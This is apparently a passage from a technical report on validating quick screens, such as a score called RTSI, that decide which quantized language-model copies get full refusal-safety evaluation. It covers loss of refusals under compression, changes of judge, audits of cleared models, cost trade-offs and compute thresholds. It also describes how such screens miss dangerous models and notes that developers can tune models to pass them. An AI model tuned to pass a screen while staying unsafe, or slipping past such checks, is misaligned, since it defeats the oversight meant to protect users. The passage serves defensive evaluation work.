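The chat template can change a screen's verdict without any change to the weights. On Patodiya's screen, the two community files that recovered with the right template went from 5 and 6 out of 15, low enough to be flagged, to 13 and 15, which would have passed. Without it, the models had continued into invented turns of conversation in 28 of their 30 answers. The flag was still useful, because the files came without a template and a user who downloaded them would have had the faulty version. A developer should screen each model with the template that users will get.

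Screens that compare a copy with its baseline can also miss poor performance that both share. Patodiya found this with a small model called deepseek-coder-1.3B. All twelve of its files, including the 16-bit baseline, solved between one and six of the 15 tasks, so none looked suspicious by comparison. The 16-bit file solved about 10% of the full benchmark, whereas the model's developers had reported 65% on an easier version with their own prompt. The files lack a setting that tells the software how to split up text, but other files without it work, so Patodiya left the cause open.

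RTSI also measures change from a baseline. If new software damages refusals equally in the original model and its compressed copies, every score could stay near zero. A developer should therefore fully evaluate the baseline on the new software before comparing compressed copies with it.

### Settings that are not in the file

Some changes, such as compressing the KV cache, happen only when the model runs. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* tested eleven models with compressed caches on 1,894 prompts. The bit width at which refusals collapsed differed by up to four bits between model families, so no single setting was safe for all of them. The researchers also tested E5M2, a standard 8-bit cache format, in vLLM, a program for serving models to many users. Qwen2.5-7B had a "conditional flip" rate of 30.3%, presumably the share of refusals that changed to compliance. This was about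 150 times the rate in a simulation with evenly spaced 8-bit values.

Kadadekar's *Technical Report — Conclusive Synthesis, Phase 6* reports more reassuring results for a different 8-bit cache format, E4M3, on models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. The tests varied the temperature, the batch size and whether the software reused cached text. Across 8,976 matched pairs of replies to harmful prompts, the safety verdict never differed between the 8-bit and 16-bit caches. E4M3 stores values more precisely than E5M2 but over a narrower range. The models were also smaller than Qwen2.5-7B, so the two studies can't show whether the format or the model explains the difference in results. "8-bit cache" is therefore too vague a description of a screen's stack.

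Even the number of requests that a server handles at once can change a model's reply. Servers process requests in batches, and the batch size affects the order of some calculations, which affects how the results are rounded. If two possible next words are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) measured how often this affects refusals.

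The first test covered three small models. Automatic scoring showed that 0.51% of safety verdicts changed with the batch conditions, compared with 0.14% of verdicts on ordinary tasks. A person then reviewed 63 apparent changes and found only 17 genuine, which lowered the estimate to about 0.16%. In a larger test of 15 models, the rate ranged from zero to 2.39%, and safety verdicts were no more likely to change than others. When Kadadekar reran 55 cases that had changed before, 22 changed again with vLLM's standard settings, and none changed with a setting that makes calculations independent of the batch.

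These rates are too small to make a safe configuration lose 10 points of refusals, but they could change the result in a borderline case. At 0.16%, fewer than one reply in 220 would change. A single changed reply could be enough to alter the result for the 3-billion-parameter Llama at Q4_K_M, which is exactly on the 10-point line. Kadadekar recommends testing at the batch setting the deployed model will use.

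Temperature can have a larger effect. In *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, Prasad and Pal (2026) tested nine models at three levels of precision and six temperatures, with about 322,000 replies in total. At the highest temperature, their measure of instability in a model's decisions reached 53%, although the average success rate of attacks changed much less. The combined effect of quantization and high temperature was generally no worse than the sum of their separate effects. RTSI's labels come from a setting with no randomness, so a developer who serves the model at a high temperature needs new labels based on several replies to each prompt.

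### Rarer and milder cases

Prasad and Pal's results also suggest that dangerous copies are less common in some groups of models than in Kadadekar's matrix. They quantized nine models to 4 bits with AWQ, and attacks succeeded no more often than before on seven of them. The clearest deterioration was in SmolLM3-3B, which already had the weakest defences. Its attack success rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%. In Kadadekar's matrix, three of the five AWQ copies are dangerous. The two shares aren't directly comparable, because the studies used different models, prompts and judges, and Kadadekar's AWQ results also include a change of software. Still, a developer shouldn't assume that either share applies to a new collection of models.

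A screen is less worthwhile when a smaller share of models is dangerous, though this doesn't by itself change recall. RTSI flagged all five AWQ copies in its matrix. If it flagged every copy in a collection where one in nine was dangerous, it would save no evaluations, and eight of every nine evaluations would find no danger.

Recall does change if the dangerous cases become milder. In five of Kadadekar's ten dangerous rows, the refusal rate fell by more than 20 points, and in the other five it fell by between 11 and 16. With a cutoff of 0.40, where RTSI's high-risk band begins, the screen would catch three of the five severe cases and none of the five milder ones. The 60% recall among severe cases would therefore not help a developer predict how well that cutoff works on a collection with only mild cases. RTSI's normal cutoff of 0.10 catches all ten, but cases milder than any in the matrix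 could still fall below it.

Medical researchers call this spectrum bias. Ransohoff and Feinstein described it in *Problems of Spectrum and Bias in Evaluating the Efficacy of Diagnostic Tests* (1978), where they asked why so many promising tests had later proved disappointing. One example was carcinoembryonic antigen, a substance in the blood that doctors had hoped to use to detect bowel cancer. Ransohoff and Feinstein argued that a study needs a broad range of both sick and healthy people, because a test can look more accurate than it is if the sick are very sick or the healthy are very healthy.

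*Empirical Evidence of Design-Related Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Tests* (Lijmer, Mol and colleagues, 1999) compared 218 evaluations of medical tests. Some evaluations used people known to be ill and a separate group of healthy people, while others used the mix of patients whom doctors would actually test. The diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds of a positive result in people with the disease divided by the odds in people without it, was on average three times as high in evaluations of the first kind.

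RTSI's specificity of 66% on Kadadekar's matrix comes almost entirely from easy cases. Of the 35 rows that aren't on the dangerous list, 22 are copies at roughly 5 bits per weight or more. Most of these hardly differ from the original, and RTSI clears 21 of the 22. It clears only two of the other 13, which are in the four most compressed formats. Six of those 13 had lost both quality and refusals, so flagging them was useful, but RTSI still clears only two of the remaining seven. A registry that used RTSI only on heavily compressed copies would save very few evaluations.

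### A different judge

A new judge can change which models count as dangerous even when the replies and the scores stay the same, as the earlier comparison of the phrase search with gemma3:12b showed for Kadadekar's ten rows. Changing the prompts can have a similar effect. In the Phase 6 synthesis, Kadadekar reports that the kappa between two general-purpose language models acting as judges was 0.69 on a mixed set of tasks and 0.83 on four standard sets of safety prompts. A judge that is reliable on plainly harmful requests may therefore be less reliable on other material.

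Some judges also measure different things. Kadadekar compared general-purpose models with two specialised safety classifiers, ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 3, and found that they agreed less often than chance would predict, with kappas between −0.13 and −0.26. The general models assessed whether the reply was a refusal, while the classifiers assessed the harmfulness of the prompt and reply together. A developer who replaced one kind of judge with the other would change what counts as dangerous, so the old recall figure would no longer apply.

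A change of judge is the cheapest of the four changes to check if the developer has kept the models' replies, because the new judge can relabel them without anyone running the models again. Kadadekar's second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, cost about $25 in total. The developer can then count how many configurations change category and recalculate the screen's recall with the new labels.

### A sepsis alarm in a new hospital

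A well-known medical case shows that a model's performance can fall far even when it was developed on plentiful data. Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, sells hospitals a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The company developed it on about 405,000 patient encounters from three health systems. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it before independent researchers had published a large test.

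Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) ran such a test at the University of Michigan's hospital, in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. They examined 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. Epic's model had an area under the ROC curve of 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that the company had reported. At the cutoff they studied, the model raised an alarm in 18% of stays but caught only 33% of the sepsis cases.

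The model's clearances still looked accurate, since about 95% of the stays without an alarm were free of sepsis. But 93% of all stays were free of sepsis, so a hospital that checked only the accuracy of clearances could have missed the problem.

This result comes from one hospital, and part of the gap may come from differences in how Epic and the researchers defined sepsis and its onset. But for a hospital relying on the alarm, a difference in definitions is as serious as a difference in patients. The case also shows that a large development sample doesn't guarantee good performance elsewhere, since Epic had thousands of times as many cases as Kadadekar has rows.

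Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) argue in *There Is No Such Thing as a Validated Prediction Model* that no single external test can establish that a model is valid, because patients differ between places, hospitals measure things differently, and both change over time. Van Calster and colleagues want researchers to study how much performance varies across settings instead of declaring a model valid. By the same reasoning, an AI screen's recall should always be reported with the models, software stack, judge and date of the test.

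### Tests on models and tools the builder did not use

A builder can test how well a screen transfers in four increasingly demanding ways:

1. Leave out a whole model family, build the screen on the others and test it on the missing family.
2. Do the same with a quantization method.
3. Freeze the screen and test it on models released afterwards.
4. Have another team test the frozen screen on its own stack, with its own full evaluation.

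The first two need no new data. The builder can run a rough version on the published RTSI scores, resetting the cutoff each time to just below the lowest remaining dangerous score. The table compares this with the earlier rule based on bits per weight, refitted in the same way.

| Left out | Dangerous rows left out | Caught by RTSI | Caught by bits per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 5 | 5 | 5 |
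| Mistral | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Phi | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| AWQ and GPTQ | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| GGUF | 3 | 2 | 3 |

Leaving out model families gives the same totals as leaving out single rows, nine of ten for RTSI and ten of ten for bits per weight. But when AWQ and GPTQ are left out, the least compressed dangerous row that remains has 3.44 bits per weight. The bits-per-weight rule therefore clears every AWQ and GPTQ copy, at about 4 bits, and misses all seven dangerous ones, while RTSI catches all seven. This is the best evidence in the matrix that measuring a model's replies can be more useful than reading its label.

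The evidence is still limited because RTSI's weights and ranges were calculated from all 45 rows, including the ones left out here. A full test would recalculate them without those rows. RTSI also flagged all eleven AWQ and GPTQ copies, both safe and dangerous. Following the rule that missing input must trigger a flag, and sending every copy in an unfamiliar format to full evaluation, would have led to the same eleven decisions.

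Chimeraforge has specified a proper test in *Technical Report 163*. The plan covers at least six model families and eight quantization methods, or 48 configurations, with about 75,000 replies and three judges. It holds out at least one quantization method, but is inconsistent about model families, giving the minimum held out as two in one place and one in another. The main result would be the area under the ROC curve on the held-out families. The work was waiting for computing resources when Chimeraforge published the plan. In June 2026, *Technical Report 167* described a separate follow-up on whether RTSI predicts danger in new models as "scaffolded", meaning set up but not completed.

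The planned test would be an improvement, but it is too small to establish high recall. Two families in eight formats make 16 configurations, and about four of them would be dangerous if the share is the same as in the original matrix. Even if the screen caught all four and the four were independent, the one-sided lower bound on its recall would be only 47%. The area under the ROC curve would measure how well the score ranks configurations, not how many dangerous ones the chosen cutoff catches.

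A held-out group can also contain only one kind of case. *Technical Report 167* reports this problem in a related screen, meant to predict where safety judges would disagree. All ten usable configurations in the held-out group had substantial disagreement. With no negative cases, the researchers could not calculate the area under the ROC curve. Similarly, researchers cannot measure a safety screen's recall on a held-out family with no dangerous copies. Phi and Qwen each have one dangerous row in Kadadekar's matrix, so recall for each can only be 0% or 100%.

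Patodiya's screen for broken files has come closer to being tested on new models. Patodiya tuned it on 24 configurations of Qwen2.5-Coder, only one of which was broken, and then applied it with fixed cutoffs to 15 model lines. Of the seven failures it found, one was the broken file from the tuning data, three were other copies of the same model, and three came from two other model lines. A total failure to write working code is easier to recognise than a partial loss of refusals, but the result shows that a simple screen can transfer when it directly tests the behaviour that matters.

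*Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* reports that the diagnostic for compressed caches also predicted the correct direction for models left out of its development, for a different quantizer and for fresh prompts. This is encouraging, but it doesn't establish the diagnostic's recall at a fixed cutoff.

An independent test of RTSI needs replies from several compressed copies of the same model to the same prompts. Kadadekar looked for a suitable published collection and found none. Some projects had published only summary scores, and another had not yet released its replies. Groups that already run full evaluations could publish the text of their refusals, which would let others test a frozen screen without running the models. They could leave out any harmful replies, as long as they reported how many there were.

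### When a new cutoff is enough

If only the scale has changed, the developer can keep the score and adjust the cutoff. In the example where every range doubled, halving the cutoff to 0.05 flags the same 22 rows as before. The developer can estimate the adjustment by scoring some of the same configurations on the old and new stacks. If the new scores are consistently half the old ones, halving the cutoff should work. This method needs no new safety labels, but it assumes that the configurations are as dangerous on the new stack as on the old one, which the developer should check by fully evaluating a few of them.

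Without such a conversion, the developer needs dangerous cases from the new stack. As before, it needs nine independent cases for an average recall of 90%, or 29 to show 90% recall with 95% confidence. If 22% of configurations are dangerous, as in Kadadekar's matrix, finding nine takes about 41 full evaluations and 29 takes about 131. If one in nine is dangerous, those numbers rise to 81 and 261.

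Kadadekar recommends recalibrating RTSI on "a small matched probe set" when moving it to a new stack. A set of ten configurations would probably include about two dangerous ones, and a cutoff based on two cases would miss the next dangerous one a third of the time. A set that small can reveal an obvious problem, but it can't show that recall is high.

The same evaluations show whether changing the cutoff is enough to fix the screen. If dangerous configurations still usually score higher than safe ones, the score is useful and the developer only needs to change the cutoff. If the developer has to flag nearly every configuration to catch the dangerous ones, as with the imaginary Llama-2 copy, the screen needs different features.

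Any results used to choose the new cutoff become part of the screen's development data. *Predict Before You Deploy* therefore requires a new held-out test after each recalibration, and safety screens should meet the same requirement. Until a developer has enough cases to both recalibrate and test the screen, the safe course is to send every configuration on the new stack to full evaluation, which also supplies the labels for choosing the new cutoff.

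## Running a screen: auditing the models it clears and weighing the costs

If a developer fully evaluates only the flagged configurations, any screen will seem to have perfect recall. Suppose a registry screens 1,000 configurations. The screen flags 200, and full evaluations show that 40 of those are dangerous. Because the screen flagged all 40 known dangerous configurations, its recorded recall is 100%. It would still be 100% if 400 of the 800 cleared configurations were also dangerous.

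Specificity has the opposite problem. The only safe configurations with a test result are the 160 false alarms, so the recorded specificity is 0% no matter how many safe configurations the screen cleared.

Medical researchers call this error verification bias. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes the same two effects, overstated sensitivity and understated specificity, in studies where only patients with a positive result get the reference test. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found verification bias in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals.

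### Estimating the misses

The registry can estimate its misses by fully evaluating a random sample of the cleared configurations. Suppose it tests 100 of the 800 and finds that two are dangerous. Each of these misses represents about eight among the 800, because the registry has tested only one in eight of the cleared configurations, whereas it has tested every flagged one. Counting them as just two misses would put recall at 40 out of 42, or 95%, which is still too high.

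Begg and Greenes published the standard correction in 1983. It assumes that the untested configurations in each group are dangerous as often as the tested ones:

recall = *Fa* / (*Fa* + *Cb*)

The screen flagged *F* configurations and cleared *C*. Among the configurations the registry tested, *a* is the share of flagged ones that were dangerous, and *b* is the share of cleared ones that were dangerous. Here *Fa* is 200 × 0.20, or 40, and *Cb* is 800 × 0.02, or 16. The screen therefore missed about 16 dangerous configurations, and its recall is 40 out of 56, or 71%.

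The correction can reverse the conclusion about a test. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give the example of 500 people who have a cancer scan. The scan is abnormal for 100 people, and 75 of them have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in five. Among the people who have a biopsy, the scan seems to have high sensitivity (91%) and poor specificity (58%). After the correction, sensitivity is 57% and specificity is 91%.

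Cronin and Vickers think the correction is unreliable when an audit finds few misses. If an audit finds two dangerous configurations in a sample of 100, the 95% confidence interval for the rate is about 0.2% to 7%. For the registry, that means 2 to 56 misses and a recall of roughly 42% to 95%. One more dangerous configuration in the sample would lower the estimated recall from 71% to 63%, and one fewer would raise it to 83%.

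Cronin and Vickers found the same fragility in published work. A study of a test for the virus that causes cervical cancer had 435 participants, of whom 122 received the reference examination. Its corrected sensitivity was 100%, but a single missed case would have lowered that to 70%. A heart disease study with 32 missed cases was much more stable. Its corrected sensitivity was 65%, and having 25 or 40 missed cases instead would have changed that by only three percentage points.

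The correction also depends on how the registry chooses which cleared models to test. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* (de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues, 2011) states that the correction assumes the choice is effectively random within each group. If testers pick the cleared models that look suspicious, they will probably overestimate the misses. If they pick small models because those are cheap to run, the estimate could be too high or too low.

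Dunn and Beltran (2026), in *Beyond survivorship bias*, discuss models that predict drug safety from records of past tests. Chemists rejected some kinds of compound before anyone tested them, and reweighting the other results can't recover the missing outcomes. Similarly, a registry that never audits its largest models can't infer their miss rate from audits of smaller ones, so every cleared configuration needs some chance of an audit.

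### An audit of 66 cleared files

Patodiya's study of the Ollama library includes an unusually detailed audit of this kind. Patodiya tuned the screen on 24 configurations, 23 of which worked. Those 23 had solved 39 of the benchmark's 164 tasks in common, and the screen used the first 15 of these. It was therefore perfect by design on the tuning data, where every working configuration solved all 15 tasks and the broken one solved none. Using easy tasks also limited false alarms. Patodiya calculates that 94% of random 15-task sets would have flagged at least one working configuration.

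The screen flagged any file that solved fewer than 9 of the 15 tasks. At first it flagged 50 of the 305 files, but 11 of those were due to a scoring error, and rescoring left 39. One task's slow tests could time out when several ran at once, and the scorer marked that task as failed for every file. When every configuration fails a task, that is a good reason to check the software before attributing the failures to the models.

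Fifteen of the 39 flagged files were failures, meaning they solved at most 16 of the 164 tasks. These were the seven broken files described earlier, seven copies of deepseek-coder-1.3B and one copy of another small model. Eight other flagged files solved more than 16 tasks on the full benchmark, and Patodiya did not run it on the remaining 16 files.

For the audit, Patodiya drew 56 cleared files at random, up to six from each of ten model families, and added ten from an earlier version of the study. Patodiya ran each file on 49 tasks that were not in the screen. A file that solves 17 tasks can't be a failure, so most files did not need the full benchmark. Fifty reached 17 on the audit tasks alone, and another 14 reached it when their screening tasks were counted too. The last two solved 65 and 44 tasks on the full benchmark, so none of the 66 files was a failure.

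This is encouraging, but the screen could still have missed many failures. The 56 random draws represent 223 files, and Patodiya calculates with 95% confidence that at most 22 of those are failures. If there were 22, the screen would have caught only 15 of 37 failures, a recall of about 41%.

The bound is conservative. Patodiya counted one file as a failure because the registry had replaced it before the audit. Drawing the same number of files from each family also left more room for undetected failures in the larger families. A simple random draw of 56 files with no failures would have given a bound of 10 misses, or 60% recall. Any failures among the 16 flagged files without a full run would raise recall further.

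The audit also left out the 11 files that rescoring moved from flagged to cleared. They now score 9 or 10 out of 15, right at the cutoff, where misses are most likely. A developer who corrects a screen should audit the files whose results changed.

The screen tests coding, not safety, and the audit looked only for near-total failure. The 2-bit copy of one 1.5-billion-parameter coding model passed the screen with 13 out of 15 but solved only 10 of the 49 audit tasks, while a 4-bit copy solved 28. A model that has stopped refusing some harmful requests may be more like the 2-bit copy than the completely broken models, and a short set of easy prompts could miss it.

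### The elusion test in legal document review

Lawyers routinely run a version of this audit. In a lawsuit, each side may have to hand over the relevant documents from a collection too large to read. Its lawyers use search terms or software to find them, then read a random sample of the documents the search didn't select. The share of relevant documents in that sample is the elusion rate.

Favro's *Order Addressing the Parties' Dispute re Elusion Testing and Additional Search Terms* describes a test in a patent case from 2023. The court had appointed Favro as special master to settle disputes over documents. One company had set aside 662,502 documents as irrelevant. Its reviewers read a sample of 2,397 of these and found two relevant ones, an elusion rate of 0.08%. Favro estimated from this rate that the company had missed about 530 relevant documents.

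An additional search term then turned up 28 more documents, all of them relevant and none of them in the sample. The sample covered only about 0.4% of the pile, so it had roughly a 90% chance of containing none of the 28. Favro decided that the low elusion rate might be misleading and ordered the company to review the results of another search.

A low elusion rate (the share of discarded documents that are relevant) doesn't mean high recall. In an example from *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, by Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, 5% of 900,000 discarded documents are relevant. The review missed those 45,000 documents and found 55,000 relevant ones, so its recall is 55%. In another example, reviewers read 1,500 discarded documents and find ten relevant ones. The estimated recall is 67%, with an interval from 41% to 83%. Ahmadia and colleagues attribute the wide interval to the rarity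 of relevant documents, not to careless sampling.

ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* recommends sampling both the documents that reviewers have already read and the discarded ones. A model registry already has the equivalent of the results for the first group, because it fully evaluates every flagged configuration. It also has far fewer models than a law firm has documents, so an audit can cover a much larger share of them, although each full evaluation takes longer than reading a document.

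### Planning an audit

The size of an audit depends on how many misses the registry needs to rule out. In the earlier example, the screen caught 40 dangerous configurations, so a recall of at least 90% allows no more than four misses among the 800 it cleared. The table shows how many of the 800 the registry would have to audit to establish different levels of recall with 95% confidence, assuming the audit finds no dangerous configurations.

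| Recall to show | Misses allowed | Cleared configurations to audit |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10 | 190 |
| 90% | 4 | 360 |
| 95% | 2 | 505 |

Showing 90% recall would take 360 audits on top of the 200 flagged evaluations, so the screen would save only 440 of the 1,000 evaluations. The registry can do fewer audits per batch if it pools the results from several batches. If it audits one cleared configuration in eight and finds none dangerous, it can rule out more than 22 misses in total, whether the audit covers one batch or four. Recall is then at least 65% if the screen caught 40 dangerous configurations in one batch, and at least 88% if it caught 160 in four. Pooling works only if the screen, the stack and the kinds of models stay the same across batches.

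An audit has five steps:

1. Before drawing the sample, write down the minimum acceptable recall, the definition of danger, the sample size and the response to a miss.
2. List every cleared file with its hash, a code computed from the file's contents, and draw from the list with a random number generator.
3. Give the sampled models the same full evaluation as the flagged ones.
4. Hide the screen's result from whoever labels the replies.
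5. Scale up the number of misses and report recall as a range.

A registry takes a risk if it uses a shorter test, or relies on complaints from users, for the models that the screen cleared. De Groot and colleagues show why with a study of the elbow extension test, which doctors use to rule out fractures. Patients who failed the test had an X-ray, while most who passed had a phone call a week or so later. However, 181 patients who passed had an X-ray anyway. Based on those X-rays, the test's clearances were less reliable than the study had reported and fell below the required 97%.

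Hiding the screen's result matters because reviewers who know a model was cleared may judge its borderline replies more leniently. Ahmadia and colleagues recommend a second pass in which reviewers see the original result, reconsider any disagreement and log every label they change.

Ahmadia and colleagues consider a simple random draw sufficient in most cases. If the registry wants to look harder at some groups, such as new formats or scores just below the cutoff, it can draw from each group separately. It then has to scale up each group's results separately. Suppose 200 of the 800 cleared configurations have scores near the cutoff and the other 600 have lower scores. The registry audits 60 of the first group and finds two dangerous ones, then audits 40 of the second group and finds none. The estimate is about seven misses. Pooling the two groups would give 16, because both dangerous configurations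 came from the group that the registry sampled more heavily.

Even with 40 clean results, the 600 low scores could still include about 40 misses. A registry that audited only scores near the cutoff would learn nothing about models that the screen gets badly wrong, such as the imaginary copy in the previous section that lost half its refusals and scored 0.004.

### After a miss

A miss means users may already have a dangerous model. The registry should withdraw the file. It should also have a person check the replies, because one wrong label can move the estimated recall by about ten points. It should then evaluate the file's closest relatives, including other copies of the same model and other models quantized the same way. This targeted search serves the same purpose as the extra search terms in Favro's case. Any dangerous relatives count towards the total misses, but the registry should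 leave them out of the sampled miss rate because it didn't choose them at random.

Next the registry compares the estimated recall with the minimum it set in advance. If the minimum was 80%, an estimate of 71% fails, and the registry should evaluate the remaining cleared models or lower the cutoff.

Resetting the cutoff from audit results is easy to get wrong. Messoudi and Mansar (2026), in *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*, studied fast models that score yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to block a message. They wanted to limit the share of harmful cases among those the model let through. When they chose a cutoff whose observed share met the limit, the share in new data exceeded it 51.7% of the time. With Learn-then-Test, the method described earlier that guards against cutoffs that meet the limit only by chance, the share exceeded the limit 7.8% of the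 time. But Learn-then-Test found no acceptable cutoff in 129 of 282 attempts, and the safe choice then was to let nothing through.

Messoudi and Mansar's datasets were roughly half harmful. Where dangerous models are rare, a registry should set a target for recall, the share of dangerous models the screen catches, rather than a limit on the share of cleared models that are dangerous, because even clearing models at random can meet that limit.

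### When to validate again

The table lists changes that should prompt new tests, even after a successful audit.

| Change | Response |
|---|---|
| A new file under an existing name | Screen the new file, whatever the old result |
| A new model family, a much larger model, or a new quantizer, inference program, template or decoding setting | Fully evaluate every affected configuration until there are enough cases to test the screen again |
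| A new judge | Relabel the stored replies and recalculate recall |
| A new jailbreak, or a new definition of danger | Run the revised full evaluation on a fresh sample of cleared models |
| New features, weights or cutoff | Audit new cases |
| A sharp change in the share of models flagged | Look for an unnoticed change in the stack and enlarge the next audit |

The first row matters in practice because the registry replaced one of the files in Patodiya's audit between the original screening and the audit. If each clearance is tied to a file's hash, a replacement file won't be cleared on the basis of the old file's result.

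A screen also loses value once developers can tune their models to pass it. Similarly, according to Dunn and Beltran, drug-design software can improve a molecule's predicted safety without making the molecule safer.

### What a screen saves

The expected cost of running a screen at a given cutoff is:

cost = *Ns* + (*F* + *A*)*e* + *Mm*

There are *N* configurations. Screening one costs *s* and fully evaluating one costs *e*. Of these configurations, *F* are flagged and *A* are audited. The registry is expected to release *M* dangerous configurations, each at a cost of *m*. Raising the cutoff reduces *F* but increases *M*. Fully evaluating every configuration costs *Ne*.

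The next table applies this to RTSI for a new batch of 45 configurations with the same makeup as Kadadekar's. The expected misses follow from the earlier result that a cutoff just below the lowest of ten dangerous scores misses one new dangerous configuration in 11. The last three columns give the total, measured in full evaluations, for different values of *m*, excluding screening and audits.

| Cutoff | Full evaluations | Expected misses | A miss costs 1 | A miss costs 5 | A miss costs 50 |
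|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (test all) | 45 | 0 | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| 0.10 | 22 | 0.9 | 23 | 27 | 67 |
| 0.13 | 20 | 1.8 | 22 | 29 | 111 |
| 0.20 | 16 | 3.6 | 20 | 34 | 198 |

If a miss is no worse than one wasted evaluation, the highest cutoff is best. If a miss is as bad as five wasted evaluations, a cutoff of 0.10 is best. If it is worse than about 25, the registry should test every model.

Skipping evaluations saves little money in this case. Kadadekar estimates that generating the safety replies took 35 GPU-hours and judging them took 15, or about one GPU-hour for each of the 51 rows. Clearing 23 rows therefore saves about 23 GPU-hours, or about $18 at the $0.77 an hour Kadadekar paid to rent a graphics card for the larger models.

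Even $18 overstates the saving. The 35 hours include 485 general knowledge and science questions per row, which a safety test doesn't need. RTSI also requires the replies to 100 harmful requests from the full evaluation, so the developer still has to generate more than a fifth of the safety replies for each cleared row. If every reply takes the same time, the net saving is about 13 GPU-hours, or $10. Making the eleven AWQ and GPTQ copies took 12 GPU-hours, so each copy took slightly more GPU time to make than to test.

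At about 75 cents per evaluation, the limit of 25 evaluations comes to $19. In the registry with 1,000 configurations, the screen avoids 700 evaluations after the audit but releases about 14 dangerous configurations (the 16 misses minus the two that the audit found). That gives a limit of 50 evaluations per miss, or about $38. If there were 56 misses, the limit would fall to about $10. Withdrawing a faulty model would probably cost more than any of these limits in staff time, so at these prices the registry should test everything.

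Patodiya might also have been able to run the full benchmark on all 305 files. The screen took a median of 30 seconds per file, and the full benchmark has about 11 times as many tasks. At that rate, testing every file would take roughly 28 hours on one graphics card, not counting downloads.

Stopping each test as soon as the verdict is certain would reduce the work. A file that solves 70% of the tasks reaches the required 17 after about 24 tasks, only about nine more than the 15-task screen, and there are no misses to estimate. The saving is smaller for refusals, because a model has to pass many more prompts before the verdict is certain. The original 3-billion-parameter Llama refused 168 of 220 prompts, so a copy that has refused 147 can't have lost 10 points. A copy that refuses at the same rate as the original would need about 192 prompts to reach 147 refusals.

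Testing everything is also better when the screen flags most configurations or when there are too few dangerous cases to validate the screen. A registry that can't run every evaluation at once can still use the screen to decide which to run first.

A screen that clears models is worth more when full evaluations are expensive. If each evaluation needed a team of specialists and cost $20,000, avoiding 700 of them would save $14 million, and the screen would be worthwhile unless each miss cost more than $1 million. The registry would still need an audit to check that misses were as rare as it assumed, but the savings would cover a large one.

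The harm from a miss also depends on how quickly someone notices it and whether the registry can undo the release. Five of the broken files in Patodiya's study stayed in the Ollama library unchanged from August to October 2026, although anyone who ran them could see that they didn't work. A loss of refusals is harder to notice. When a registry deletes a dangerous file, it can't recall the copies people have already downloaded.

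## Screens used for frontier models: compute thresholds and preliminary tests

Laws and company policies also screen frontier models, the most capable ones. The danger is usually something the model can do, such as helping to make a biological weapon or breaking into a well-defended network. Fully evaluating such abilities can take specialists weeks, so most of the rules start with something quicker: an estimate of the computation used in training, a set of automated tests, or a comparison with a model that has already been fully evaluated.

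The table shows how each rule picks models, where its cutoff came from and what happens to the models it clears. It has no column for misses because no regulator or developer has published a miss rate for any of these rules.

| Rule | Picks models by | Source of the cutoff | Cleared models |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Training compute | A round number near the largest models of 2023 | No systemic-risk evaluation, unless regulators designate the model |
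| California's SB 53 | Training compute | A round number from a 2023 US executive order | No duty to publish a safety assessment |
| Anthropic's policy | Judgement that a model is much more capable | No published number | Wait for the next regular risk report |
| Google's framework | Signs of a material gain in capability | Google's judgement | Release without a new full assessment |
| OpenAI's framework | Automated tests | Scores that OpenAI sets in advance | No in-depth tests, unless its safety advisers want them |
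| EU Code of Practice | Similarity to an assessed model | The assessed model's own scores | No outside evaluators |

### Training compute as a first filter

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. For most language models, it is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens in the training text. The EU AI Act (2024) presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then test the model, including with adversarial attacks, and assess and reduce any systemic risks. A developer can argue that its model is an exception. The European Commission can also apply these requirements to a model below the threshold, taking account of its benchmark results and number of users.

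California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, counting both the original training and later fine-tuning. Developers above the threshold must publish a report on each new model. Those with annual revenue over $500 million must also publish a framework for assessing catastrophic risks, follow it and summarize the results. The law doesn't prescribe particular tests, so its threshold mainly determines who has to explain their testing. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to show how it meets the new legal requirements. That document relies on these legal thresholds, but the company's main safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, does not.

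The formula gives these estimates for four well-known open models:

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion active per token | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Falcon 180B | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |

Only the largest Llama is above the EU line, and none of the four is above California's.

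Neither cutoff was fitted to a set of dangerous models. The EU's is close to outside estimates of the compute used to train GPT-4, the leading model when lawmakers were negotiating the Act. California's comes from an executive order that President Biden signed when no known model had reached 10²⁶ operations. There is therefore no in-sample recall that could overstate how well the cutoffs work, but there is also no evidence that dangerous models lie above either cutoff.

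Heim and Koessler (2024) defend compute as a first filter in *Training Compute Thresholds*. Compute tends to rise with capability, and a developer can estimate it before there is a model to test. Outsiders can check it, and a high threshold spares small developers because only rich companies can afford to cross it. Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude measure of risk. They want regulators to use it as what diagnostic testing calls a triage test, to decide which models deserve a closer look. They reject it as a replacement for that closer look, whose findings should be the basis for any safety requirements.

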